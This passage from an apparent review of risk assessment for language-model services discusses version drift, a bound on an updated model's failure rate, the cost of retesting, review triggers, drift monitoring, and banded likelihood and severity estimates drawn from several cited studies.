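Evidence from a driving test applies to one version of the software. Every study with measured failure rates likewise relies on the model staying the same, which is hard to ensure when another company runs it. Tunctürk and colleagues called GPT-5-mini and Gemini by their general names without specifying a dated version, so the supplier could change either model without notice. They ran Qwen as a downloaded model, which gives a team more control over changes. Chen and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

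Zhao's list of parts that can change includes the language model, the prompt, the randomness settings, the document search, the filters and the software that routes requests. In the TORTUS study, one extra step raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 in 25 notes. In the actuarial network, the calculated probability of success was 87.1% when all agents ran with low randomness and 59.2% at the default setting. The developers did not check those figures against successful runs, but the difference shows how much a seemingly minor setting can affect the estimate.

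Updating a model doesn't make all the old evidence worthless. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of demands with a different answer.

Suppose a team tested the old version on 1,000 independent demands without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The team then runs both versions on logged demands and finds different answers on 2% of them. The new version's failure rate is therefore at most about 2.3%, plus some sampling error in the 2%. The team doesn't need an answer key for this comparison, and checking only the answers that differ may lower the limit considerably. This works for hazard codes but not for medical notes, because two versions will hardly ever write the same sentences and somebody has to judge whether the differences matter.

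Repeating the full test gets expensive. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent demands without a failure. If two doctors were each paid £5 to check a note, a rough figure based on the TORTUS study, the checks would cost £2,990 per version, or about £36,000 a year with monthly updates. Real costs would be higher, because some notes would contain errors and the team would have to fix them and restart the test.

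Zhao recommends giving each claim a review date and a list of changes that would make it expire sooner. He separates changes in the service, in how people use it, and in the oracle, because each affects a different part of the evidence. For example, a new scoring guide for reviewers changes the oracle and can raise the measured failure rate even if the system behaves as before. Wisakanto and colleagues name similar triggers: a major model update, a newly discovered exploit, or a scheduled review. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating their calculation before every release, as programmers already do with automated tests.

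Edge Case Research's approach after release compares the fleet's driving conditions with those in the test data and sets alarms on early signs of trouble. Custers and Aslansefat measure changes in their insurance data with the population stability index, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. They do not cite driving work for it. Both methods can show that conditions have changed, but a team must retest the system to learn whether it fails more often.

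### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues want rough estimates that cover every serious way an AI system might harm society. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", whereas Zhao wants a tested upper bound for one group of users. Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds below 1 in 10¹². They also choose one of six severity levels, from small but real harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

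To place a scenario in a band, assessors break it into steps and estimate the probability of each, for example that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows. A test in which attackers bypass a safety filter 30% of the time can inform the estimate for one step, but it doesn't give the probability of the whole scenario. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions, compare reasons when their estimates differ, and keep the highest estimate that still has support after discussion.

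The tool is not as cautious about combining risks, because it reports the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of system features. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. An OR gate would give that figure, but taking the maximum does not. The tool also produces a grid with the number of scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader can still see that there are ten.

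Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that a neural network, unlike a power grid, cannot be split into parts with known failure rates. This matters little for the hazard tree, which treats each language model as a single basic event and breaks down only the system around it. Their objection that an AI can fail in ways the tree leaves out is more serious for agents that choose their own steps. It is most serious for the bowtie model, whose tree has to list an AI's strategies in advance even though the AI may invent others. Zhao limits his proposal to language model services, leaves full agents to later research, and says that nobody has yet tested his approach as a whole.

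A team that can sample demands and judge the answers can use Zhao's bound, while bands suit events that nobody can sample. But bands don't remove the uncertainty in small samples. When each chemical counts once, GPT-5-mini's estimated failure rate runs from 0.4% to 33.5%, which would cover three bands if each upper band spans a factor of ten. For such cases, Zhao advises reporting a cautious bound or stating that the evidence does not support the claim.
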